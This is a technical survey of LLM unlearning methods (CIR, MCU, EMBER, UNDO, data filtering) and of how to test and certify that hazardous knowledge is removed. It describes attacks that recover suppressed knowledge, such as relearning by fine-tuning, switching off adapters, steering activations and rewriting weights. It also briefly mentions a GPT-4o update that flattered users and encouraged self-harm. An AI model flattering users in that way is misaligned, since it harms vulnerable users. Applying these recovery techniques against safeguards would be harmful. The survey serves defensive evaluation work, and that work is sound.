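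Most unlearning methods change how a model responds to the forget set without controlling how its weights produce the new response. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the best case for this approach. They trained a model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. Korean was the content to remove. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the reference model's almost exactly in both languages.

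No practical method can match a reference model this closely, because a developer who had one wouldn't need to unlearn anything. Even so, when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized model to match the reference model's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The two matched models behaved alike before the test, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. An experiment with multiplication and division as the unwanted content gave the same result.

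Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, propose that ordinary unlearning weakens general abilities the model uses to state a fact, instead of removing the fact itself. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by losing the fact, but also by losing some of its ability to handle the word "capital", or the habit of giving an answer after "is". In a small Llama model, the update that unlearned this sentence also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

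Damage to such general abilities lowers the score on the forgotten facts, but it is easy to repair. Any text an attacker trains on is likely to use the same general patterns, so training restores them and the model can recall the facts again. This would explain how Deeb and Roger recovered forgotten facts by training on unrelated ones.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that even people, brands and other entities with no obvious connection can share internal representations, so removing one damages what the model knows about another. They treat this as a security problem because someone could submit legitimate removal requests to damage the model's knowledge of a subject nobody asked to remove.

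### Removing the common part of each update

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, tries to leave these shared representations alone. For each token, the update to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two vectors: the activation $a$ that enters the layer, and the gradient $g$, which describes how the loss depends on the layer's output:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, g\, a^\top$$

Both vectors consist mostly of general information, such as the fact that the sentence is a statement about a country. CIR identifies this part by looking at many tokens from the forget text. It computes the average vector and the *principal components*, the directions along which the vectors vary most, on the assumption that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to any one fact. It then subtracts these directions before computing the update:

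$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

Here $a'$ is the activation after CIR has removed the part along the average, and $v_1$ to $v_k$ are the principal components. CIR treats $g$ the same way. Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, though any number from 12 to 48 worked about equally well.

They combine this with a new forget term. If $m_0$ is the output of a feed-forward network in the original model and $m$ is its current output, they minimize

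$$\frac{\max(0,\; m \cdot m_0)}{\text{average of } \|m_0\|^2}$$

on the forget set. The term reaches zero when the new output no longer points at all in the direction of the old one. Sondej and Yang call it the *MLP breaking* loss, after another name for feed-forward networks.

Sondej and Yang also stop unlearning as soon as the model's loss on general text has risen by 0.1%. In 50 runs on cybersecurity facts, all using variants of CIR, later fine-tuning could undo forgetting achieved after that point but never raised accuracy above the level reached there. They think so little of the forgetting in Deeb and Roger's experiments lasted because those experiments let performance on retained material fall by as much as 5%.

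Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with facts from WMDP. They unlearned all the facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them for 100 passes, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. After this attack, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers on biosecurity questions and 30 times as much on cybersecurity questions. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, was the best earlier method they tried. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because Circuit Breakers had almost no lasting effect and so the divisor was close to zero. However, Sondej and Yang gave the earlier methods an advantage by letting them raise the loss on general text 30 times as much as CIR did.

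CIR takes less than three seconds of computation per fact on one graphics processor, but it needs a list of the facts to remove. Sondej and Yang wrote three short sentences for each WMDP question and left out unnecessary words, which cause damage. They estimate that real safety in biology and cybersecurity would require removing far more facts, which experts would have to write down, and that publishing the list would itself be dangerous. RMU's inventors wanted to avoid needing such a list by covering a whole field from samples.

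An edit aimed at specific facts may also miss them in other languages. Sondej and Yang found that an ordinary update for the Paris sentence affected the same fact 54% as strongly in German and 48% in Spanish, but only 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese.

### Which directions relearning restores

CIR is based on the idea that fine-tuning repairs what many texts share. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tests this idea by measuring how much unlearning changes each principal component of the activations and how much of that change relearning reverses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few components accounted for most of the variation and most of the change from unlearning, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The many *minor components*, along which activations vary little, changed less during unlearning and recovered less during relearning. The pattern held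 for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and for LoRA adapters trained to unlearn.

A simplified mathematical model of training predicts this. If activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, and the attacker trains for $T$ steps, the share of the unlearning change that relearning undoes is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. For example, suppose that one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has undone 95% of the change along the first, it has undone only 3% along the second.

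By this formula alone, an attacker who trained for 100 times as many steps would restore the second component too. But the paper also argues that minor components mostly encode details specific to single texts, so the updates from different training examples point in different directions along them and cancel out. More training on related text would then not help the attacker. Both arguments treat the network as approximately linear, which is reasonable for small changes but less so for long attacks.

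The resulting method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the leading components from the activations before computing the forget loss. A developer can use both CIR and MCU, because CIR filters the update and MCU changes what the loss penalizes. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on held-out facts after unlearning and after 100 passes of relearning on the other facts.

| Method | Biosecurity, unlearned → relearned | Cybersecurity, unlearned → relearned | General knowledge (MMLU) |
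|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 45.5%, 52.8% |
| MLP breaking alone | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 58.7%, 61.8% |
| With MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 60.3%, 60.4% |
| With CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 64.8%, 65.0% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 64.5%, 64.7% |

The last column gives the scores for the biosecurity model, then the cybersecurity model. Accuracy here is the average probability a model assigns to the right option, so these figures aren't directly comparable with ordinary WMDP scores.

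Relearning restored 94% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy when MLP breaking was used alone, 37% with CIR, and 20% with both CIR and MCU, taking the 25% expected from guessing as the floor. On biosecurity the shares were 87%, 12% and 4%. The lowest of these shares are among the best published results for an edit to an already trained model, and the model lost very little general knowledge.

Most of the improvement came from CIR. Without it, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning by only one to four points. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model so that small shifts in the weights don't undo the forgetting. When added to CIR, it did slightly better than MCU on cybersecurity, with 28.5% accuracy after relearning against 31.6%, but worse on biosecurity. The test sets are small. The cybersecurity set is a fifth of the questions, or about 40, so a five-point difference is about two questions.

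A second attack in the study used fine-tuning to push the unlearned model's activations on the known facts back toward the original model's. This completely reversed the effect of gradient ascent, returning cybersecurity accuracy to 58.6%. The model with CIR and MCU reached only 28.7%, less than under ordinary relearning. Like Shone and Dunlap's neuron restoration, this attack needs the original model, so it is useful mainly as a diagnostic test.

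The study did not test compression or adversarial questions. Compression is worth testing because CIR makes small, selective edits, which rounding can erase.

### Editing the embeddings

Methods that edit feed-forward networks don't change the model's *embeddings*, the table of vectors in which it looks up each token before the first block. These vectors already carry some meaning. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that a concept's traces in this table help a model relearn it.

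Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings of a few thousand tokens at most into shared features. It approximates each token's vector $e_t$ as a weighted sum of feature directions $z_i$, and allows each feature to appear in only 1% of the tokens. A feature for Harry Potter might then cover "Hogwarts" and "Harry". EMBER keeps the features that occur mainly in text about the unwanted concept, has another language model confirm them, and subtracts them:

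$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $F$ is the set of selected features, $Y_{i,t}$ is the weight of feature $i$ in token $t$, and $\delta$ sets the strength. The edit changes at most 174 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 0.14% of its vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 subjects, including Harry Potter, baseball, heroin and uranium. They fine-tuned each edited model for two passes on paragraphs about the subject that left out the answers to the test questions. After this, Llama's accuracy on the forgotten subject, averaged over all 18, was:

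| Method | Without EMBER | With EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 70% | 47% |
| CRISP, which suppresses features in the feed-forward networks | 76% | 52% |

The unedited model scored 84.4%. Combining EMBER with a similar factorization of the feed-forward networks gave the best result, 35%, but that version also lost more of what it should have kept. Accuracy on neighboring subjects fell from 92.4% to 76.4%, and on MMLU from 65.0% to 60.4%.

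It is unclear how much of this is removal. With $\delta = 1$, EMBER would subtract exactly the part of each vector that belongs to the concept. But in Llama, forgetting kept improving until $\delta$ reached 50 to 100, far more than needed to remove that part. An edit that strong pushes the vectors a long way in the opposite direction, much as UUE's adapter does with activations, and may just make the words unrecognizable to later layers. After Suslik and colleagues erased Harry Potter from a Gemma model, it answered a question about Prince Harry correctly but requested more context when asked for the main character in *Harry Potter*. A model can respond that way while its later layers still hold information about the books.

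In models that use one table both to read tokens and to predict them, someone with the weights could also use the original vectors to reverse the edit. Those vectors remain on the prediction side because Suslik and colleagues edit only the reading side, after finding that even small changes on the prediction side badly damaged the text the models wrote. The edits apply to English tokens, so they may not affect the same subject in other languages.

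EMBER costs very little. Finding the features takes about 18 seconds per subject for Llama, and the edit takes about one second.

### Distilling into new weights

All the edits described so far keep nearly all the original weights. Lee and colleagues' control model, which started from random weights, suggests a different remedy. A developer can apply any ordinary unlearning method, then distill the result into a new model. The new model, or *student*, is trained only on the outputs of the unlearned model, the *teacher*. If the teacher no longer displays the unwanted ability, its outputs give the student no examples of it to learn from.

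Lee and colleagues distilled models unlearned with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU into student models. Every student relearned the removed skill (Korean, or multiplication and division) more slowly than its unlearned teacher, and some relearned it almost as slowly as a reference model that had never learned it. The relearning text came from the forget set, but the reference model received the same training as a control.

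The student's quality depends on the teacher's. On arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it should still have been able to solve and 6.8% on those it should have forgotten. A teacher unlearned with MaxEnt had 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested a cheaper version, called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it. It shrinks the weights and adds random noise:

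$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind developers use to initialize a model, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Distillation then repairs the damaged model, using the undamaged one as the teacher. More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning but also makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text, while perfect filtering needs labels for all of it.

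A saving of 20% to 40% over pretraining again is small, so the case for distillation is strongest when a developer was going to distill anyway. Many developers already train small, cheap models to imitate large ones, and unlearning first would add little to that work. But the benefit depends on the student, because a small model that has pretrained on the web may already contain the content. The bilingual model, for example, learned to imitate the reference model perfectly and still kept its Korean.

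Bruce Lee, the first author, later went further, doubting that any method can be robust without heavy computation. The weights that support one ability also support many others, he argues, so removing that ability means rebuilding much of the network. He considers heavy damage to the weights necessary for robustness but not sufficient, so a developer would still have to run a relearning test.

This seems to contradict Sondej and Yang, who found that forgetting lasted only when it did almost no damage. But they removed a few hundred separate facts, each of which may depend on small details that a precise edit can reach. Lee and colleagues removed a language and a set of arithmetic skills, which involve large parts of a network. Sondej and Yang's attacker also trained only on facts that weren't in the test. Sondej and Yang's success therefore doesn't refute Lee and colleagues' view about broad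 abilities, and hazardous biology contains both facts and skills.

### Never learning the content

Instead of removing content from a trained model, developers can keep it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* at a larger scale than earlier studies. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

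O'Brien and colleagues' filter worked in two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. The second stage sent the rest to a small language model trained to recognize dangerous biology. It used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the first stage flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

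O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a large collection of papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models still did poorly on WMDP's biosecurity questions, whether or not they were shown the answer options. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps at most. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made Circuit Breakers stop working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

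A filtered model has little hidden content to recover, so this test measures how hard it is to teach the subject from scratch. The difficulty is not enormous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, noting that the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

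Filtering pretraining data, however carefully, can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But every combination of defenses failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, which anyone who downloads a model can do.

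The models in this study were also limited. The unfiltered one answered only about 50% of the biosecurity questions correctly, and none had been trained to act as an assistant.

Filtering whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. One version let the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

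Filtering the training data had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a model equivalent to one trained with about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, and its answers to health questions were correct a tenth as often as an ordinary model's.

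The 7,000 figure describes how little the model learned during pretraining, and it doesn't mean an attacker would need 7,000 times as much training to teach it medicine. Rathi and Radford tested fine-tuning directly and found filtered models ten times as resistant to it as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more easily than an ordinary model, despite the worry that a model must understand a subject to recognize what it should decline.

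Both kinds of filtering require a new pretraining run for each set of excluded subjects. GRAM avoids this by training removable modules, but it also has to start from an untrained model.

### Comparing the results

The following table collects the figures. The CIR and MCU results are for biosecurity and cybersecurity, in that order.

| Method | Model | Recovery budget | Outcome | General ability | Cost |
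|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 passes over 80% of the facts, tested on the rest | 29.7%, 37.2% accuracy | Down less than 1 point on MMLU | Under 3 seconds per fact |
| CIR with MCU | Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 26.4%, 31.6% | Down less than 1 point on MMLU | Similar edit, cost not reported |
| EMBER with feed-forward edits | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 passes over related paragraphs | 35%, from 84% before unlearning | Down 4.6 points on MMLU | About 20 seconds per subject for the embedding edit |
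| UNDO | Small models trained for the experiment | Fine-tuning on the forget set at several learning rates | As resistant as a filtered model, at the strongest setting | Varies with the teacher and the setting | 60–80% of retraining |
| Document filtering | 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | Scores stayed low | No loss found outside biology | A new pretraining run, plus less than 1% for filtering |
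| Token filtering | Up to 1.8 billion weights | Adversarial fine-tuning | Ten times as resistant as an unlearned model | No noticeable loss on the exams for retained subjects | A new pretraining run, plus a small share for filtering |

The rows don't form a ranking because the attacks differed, most of all in how much training they used. The attack on CIR used facts from at most about 160 questions, repeated 100 times, whereas the attack on the filtered models used 300 million tokens of scientific text. CIR might withstand that too, but nobody has reported trying. The attacks also used different kinds of data. The data for CIR excluded the tested facts, the data for UNDO came from the forget set, and the data for the filtered models covered the whole subject, which may include the answers to some test questions.

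The studies also score models differently. The CIR study averages the probability of the right option, Suslik and colleagues count correct choices, and Rathi and Radford mostly measure how well a model predicts text. The 35% for EMBER with feed-forward edits is an average over 18 subjects, while the 31.6% for CIR with MCU covers only cybersecurity, so the difference doesn't show which method left less knowledge behind. "Ten times as resistant" also means something different in each study of filtering, because each compares its models with different unlearning methods under a different attack.

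UNDO came closest to matching filtering in small models trained on two or three kinds of text, where a developer can know exactly what the reference model learned. Larger models trained on text from across the web hold each subject in more places and connect it to more of their other knowledge, which could make it harder for distillation to remove it cleanly.

Some of these methods can be compared more fairly. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture and training recipe. A tester could apply CIR with MCU to an unfiltered model, give it and a filtered model the same 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, and see whether the edit lasts as long as the filtering, which takes more compute.

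## From test results to a safety claim

A figure such as "26.4% accuracy after 100 passes of relearning" is a result for one model under one attack. A safety claim goes further by predicting what certain people will not be able to get out of the model. Test results support that prediction only for the access and effort the tests covered, so the claim has to include both.

### Four claims of rising strength

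A developer who writes that a model "has unlearned" a subject could mean any of four things:

| Claim | Access level | Tests it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-question claim: the model does not give the content when someone asks plainly | Questions only | Written and multiple-choice questions in several formats, with several answers sampled for each |
| Adversarial-question claim: the model withstands determined questioning | Questions only, from someone who knows which content the developer targeted | Automated search over wordings, long conversations and other languages, with a count of attempts |
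| Budget claim: someone who holds the weights cannot recover the content within a stated budget | The weights | Switching off components, compression, changes to activations, and relearning tests with many settings |
| Equivalence claim: nobody can tell the model from one that never learned the content | Any | Comparison with several reference models on answers, activations and speed of relearning |

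Customers who fine-tune a model through its provider need a version of the budget claim, which the assessor tests through the provider's fine-tuning service.

Even a claim that covers only plain questions requires more than one pass through a benchmark. Ren and colleagues warn against judging a model only by its most likely answer, since it may still give the forgotten answer a high probability and produce it on another try. For stronger claims, Shankar and colleagues argue that an unlearning method's security guarantee extends only as far as the adversary it was tested against. They want testers to act as an adversary who knows which unlearning procedure the developer used and adapts to it.

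The equivalence claim does not guarantee the budget claim, because a model that never learned something may learn it quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a tiny example. A model with one weight $a$ computes $ax$, where the input $x$ is either −1 or 1 and the right answer is $x$ itself. At $a = 0$ the output is always 0, so it carries no information about the right answer. The loss is

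$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

and its gradient at $a = 0$ is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore sets $a$ to 1, and every answer is correct. The model meets the equivalence claim, since it had never learned the task, but fails the budget claim for any budget of one step or more. A developer whose safety argument depends on attackers failing needs the budget claim, however cleanly the content was removed.

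### The evaluation in order

1. Name the content and the harm. "Hazardous biology" is too vague to test. The assessor needs a list of facts or skills, and an account of who could do damage with them. Deletion requests are easier to specify, which is one reason why Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning.

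2. Fix the access level, and test the model in the form that people will receive. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model, compares methods before and after the same standard fine-tuning. Methods that looked alike on the base model separated clearly afterwards. A score from before the final training or compression therefore doesn't describe the released model.

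3. Locate the change by comparing the backbone weights before and after unlearning.

4. Switch off whatever can be switched off, and run the benchmarks again. If the content returns, no further test can rescue the budget claim for anyone who holds the weights. This step costs almost nothing, so it should come before any fine-tuning.

5. Run recovery tests, and give a reference model the same treatment. Fine-tuning alone is not enough. Shankar and colleagues cite a test by Łucki and colleagues that changed a model's activations and left every weight alone. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning.

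6. Report the worst result, and a curve of recovery against budget. The average over several attacks is misleading, because an attacker needs only the best one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that testers measure budgets in tokens, steps, compute or effort, so the report should give as many of these as possible.

7. Check general ability, above all on neighboring subjects. Ren and colleagues recommend the tests that a developer already runs before any release, because the utility tests in unlearning benchmarks may not reflect them. They also describe unlearned models that fail an ordinary question when a forgotten one appears in the same prompt, a fault that separate tests miss.

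The worst result in step 6 is only the worst that the testers found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behavior under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### One adapter, two verdicts

Suppose a company's private model correctly answers 70% of four-option questions on a hazardous subject. The company adds an unlearning adapter of the kind UUE uses, and the score falls to 28%. These figures are invented.

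In the first case, the company hosts the model and lets users query it but not fine-tune it. The assessor compares the weights, finds the backbone unchanged, and switches the adapter off. The score returns to 70%, which shows that the company's model still contains the content and that the model's safety depends on keeping the adapter attached.

The assessor then asks 300 plain written questions and gets no correct answers. If the true leak rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ independent questions would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, which is 1% here. The limit applies only to questions like those in the test, so it supports the claim about plain questions but not one about cleverer wording.

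For the adversarial-question claim, the assessor lets a second language model reword each of 200 questions up to 20 times. The company also has a smaller model that it pretrained on filtered data, which serves as an imperfect reference:

| Rewordings allowed per question | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that drew a correct answer, model with adapter | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| The same, reference model | 1% | 2% | 3% |

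The claim about adversarial questions fails because the unlearned model gave the answers to 28 questions, compared with 6 for the reference model, and the curve was still rising when the test ended. The strongest accurate statement is that the hosted model did not answer plain questions on the listed content, that 20 rewordings drew answers to 14% of them, and that both results depend on the adapter running and the weights being secure.

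In the second case, the company publishes the same model with the adapter as a separate file. The model is unchanged, and every score above is still correct. But a downloader can leave out the adapter, so the recovery budget is zero and the result is 70%. The model then answers plain questions directly, and none of the four claims holds.

The company might instead merge the adapter into the backbone and publish only the merged weights. If the original backbone has never been public, there is nothing to switch off, and the verdict depends on a relearning test. The assessor runs Deeb and Roger's test on both models and gets these accuracies on the held-out facts:

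| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 28% | 55% | 66% |
| Reference model | 25% | 26% | 31% |

If the original model stays at 70% under the same training, the merged model has regained 66% of the gap between the reference and the original after 50 steps, and 90% after 500. The budget claim therefore fails at 50 steps. If the merged model had stayed level with the reference model, the company could have claimed resistance only to this kind of training, and only up to 500 steps.

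### Whether suppression is enough on a private server

Ren and colleagues think a developer can prefer suppression to removal if the model no longer reproduces the content under the expected conditions of use, though they still want research on removal to continue. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because users interact only with the finished system, and it makes no difference to them whether the content was removed or suppressed.

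Shankar and colleagues demand more for hazardous knowledge, since the people likely to misuse it may get past the interface. The disagreement is mostly about which failures the developer has to plan for. If a hosted model leaks a passage from a novel, the provider can correct it the next day. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A company can't do this with published or stolen weights, because it can't reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

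Suppression can therefore support the two claims about questions, as long as the provider also shows that its servers and weights are secure. A developer that includes theft among the risks needs the budget claim even for a model it never intends to release.

### What a failed recovery attempt shows

A failed attempt to recover content is evidence that the content is gone, but not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on who made the attempt and how hard they tried.

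Defenses usually hold up less well in independent tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues report that developers often describe defenses that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial training examples. In tests by other teams, the best results they know of held for only several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the number of steps alone is a weak measure of an attacker's effort.

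Rosati and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. The same model can be written down in many ways, because it is possible to rescale some of its weights against others so that every output stays the same. But fine-tuning adjusts the weights, so it can run faster or slower depending on how they are written. They tried this on the models of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered version had been the strongest evidence that keeping content out of pretraining slows an attacker. Each model got up to 293 training updates on WMDP biology questions, in three runs:

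| Model | Accuracy on trained questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on trained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed its apparent advantage on the trained questions, and rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance when an attacker can choose how to write the weights.

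The table supports a narrower conclusion, that a gap in relearning speed can come from how the weights are written and so can't by itself prove that knowledge is missing. Accuracy on held-out questions is a better sign of recovered knowledge, and there the faster form of the filtered model still trailed the unfiltered model by six points, although the spread between runs was about as large. The comparison also uses the filtered model's faster form but the unfiltered model as released, when a fair test would use the fastest form of each. It ran for only 293 updates, far fewer than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used.

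The same problem affects unlearned models. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model on a task, unlearned it, and measured how many steps it took to relearn. In one run, relearning took 280 steps, while a control model that had never trained on the task needed about 75. The unlearned model therefore looked much more resistant to relearning than it would if the task had been completely removed. Rewriting its weights without changing its outputs cut the 280 steps to 25. This comparison is a single run, and the control model was worse at other tasks. Still, an assessor should be suspicious of a model that relearns more slowly than a reference model, because its weights may only be hard to train.

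The practical remedy is for testers to report the training procedure, which weights it could change and how much tuning they did, and to try more than one way of writing the weights. Rosati and colleagues argue that a guarantee would need a mathematical limit on the progress any allowed attack can make, and the information left in a released model doesn't provide one. Until someone finds such a limit, the budget claim is based on experiments and can cover only the kinds of attack that testers tried.

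### What benchmark scores leave out about harm

Most of the evidence on hazardous knowledge uses the WMDP benchmark. A model's score on the public questions is a fair guide to how it does on the more sensitive questions that WMDP's creators withheld, but a much weaker guide to whether it could help someone cause harm.

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capabilities. A piece of knowledge, such as a fact, may be fairly localized in a model. A capability arises when the model combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields and mostly harmless. A model that has forgotten known security exploits might rebuild one from basic programming concepts. They also worry that a model that has forgotten one chemical route to a substance might suggest another. A multiple-choice test of the forgotten facts would not detect either ability.

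A high score can also overstate the risk, because it may reflect textbook knowledge that adds nothing to what a library offers. Even a model that has lost the content can work from documents in its prompt. But human experts are better than novices at searching the web for technical answers, so Casper and colleagues find it plausible that a model ignorant of a subject would also make worse use of search tools. They knew of no direct test of this in large models, though the answer matters a great deal for how useful removal is.

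Papers sometimes state the limits of their own results. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), for example, presents an unlearning method meant to survive 4-bit compression, but it tested the method only on multiple-choice questions and says that written answers need separate validation. A safety claim based on such results has to include these limits, because the headline score does not show them.

Tasks closer to the harm would give better evidence, such as long written answers that experts grade, or trials that measure whether people complete a relevant task better with the model than without it. These cost far more than a benchmark run, so an assessor might reserve them for models that have already passed the cheaper recovery tests.

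### Testing the whole state of knowledge

Most benchmarks check that the unwanted answer is gone and that unrelated abilities remain. An unlearned model should also answer questions on the same subject the way a model that never learned the content would. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this.

Researchers tested a reference model, Llama-3 8B, on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, and it got 65.8% of them right. They then trained it further on passages containing false versions of the facts, such as one giving the United States as Nelson Mandela's birthplace. In one setting, this lowered its accuracy to 45.7%. They then unlearned the false passages, without giving the unlearning methods any correct facts, and checked whether the original knowledge came back.

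| Method | Accuracy on all facts | Original answer returned | Different wrong answer | False answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |
| KL divergence | 42.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| NPO | 63.4% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |

The last three columns cover facts the model knew before the false passages and got wrong after them. The KL method pushes the model's predictions away from those it made before unlearning.

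All three methods removed most of the false answers, so they would have had similar scores on an ordinary forgetting measure. But only NPO brought the model close to its earlier state, and gradient ascent left it with less knowledge than before. When Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the model more broadly, by putting the names of five of these people into unrelated Wikipedia passages, its accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method, including NPO, raised it above 32.4%.

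For hazardous content, this kind of test makes equivalence harder to show. The assessor would compare the unlearned model with a filtered model across the whole surrounding subject, including the questions that both should get wrong. An unlearned model that scores 15% where the filtered model scores 25% would fail, even though its lower score looks like better forgetting.

RESTOR is a limited test of removal because it tests models only with questions, so a model could pass while its weights still held the false facts. Rezaei and colleagues also used LoRA both to teach the model the false facts and to unlearn them. The original weights therefore never encoded those facts, and returning to the earlier state was probably easier than it would be after ordinary pretraining.

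In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger suggests removing dangerous facts by training a model on so many false versions that it can't distinguish them from the true ones. In the RESTOR experiment, each false fact appeared about 60 times, yet the true answers could still be recovered without any correct text. A developer who relied on this method would therefore have to test whether unlearning the false facts brings the true ones back.

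### Safety cases based on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Publishing the weights of a hosted model changes the setting, so it calls for a new safety case.

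*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) presents a case based on *inability*, the argument that a system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. It contrasts this with *control*, the argument that existing safeguards prevent the harm. By these definitions, a masking component can only support a control argument, because an inability argument must hold with that component switched off. An unlearning method can support an inability argument only if it removes the content.

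Their template breaks the top-level claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. It uses cyberattacks as its example:

- The developer identifies the easiest ways the system could cause serious harm, for instance by helping a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- For each one, the developer picks proxy tasks, such as security puzzles, and justifies them with expert judgment or experiments.
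- Testers measure the system on those tasks, alone and with human help, and show that it does not lift the person to the level of a more skilled attacker.
- The developer lists *defeaters*, the ways in which the argument could fail despite the evidence.

A developer could use a WMDP score in this chain of reasoning only as a result on a proxy task, and would have to justify inferring anything about real attacks from answers to multiple-choice questions.

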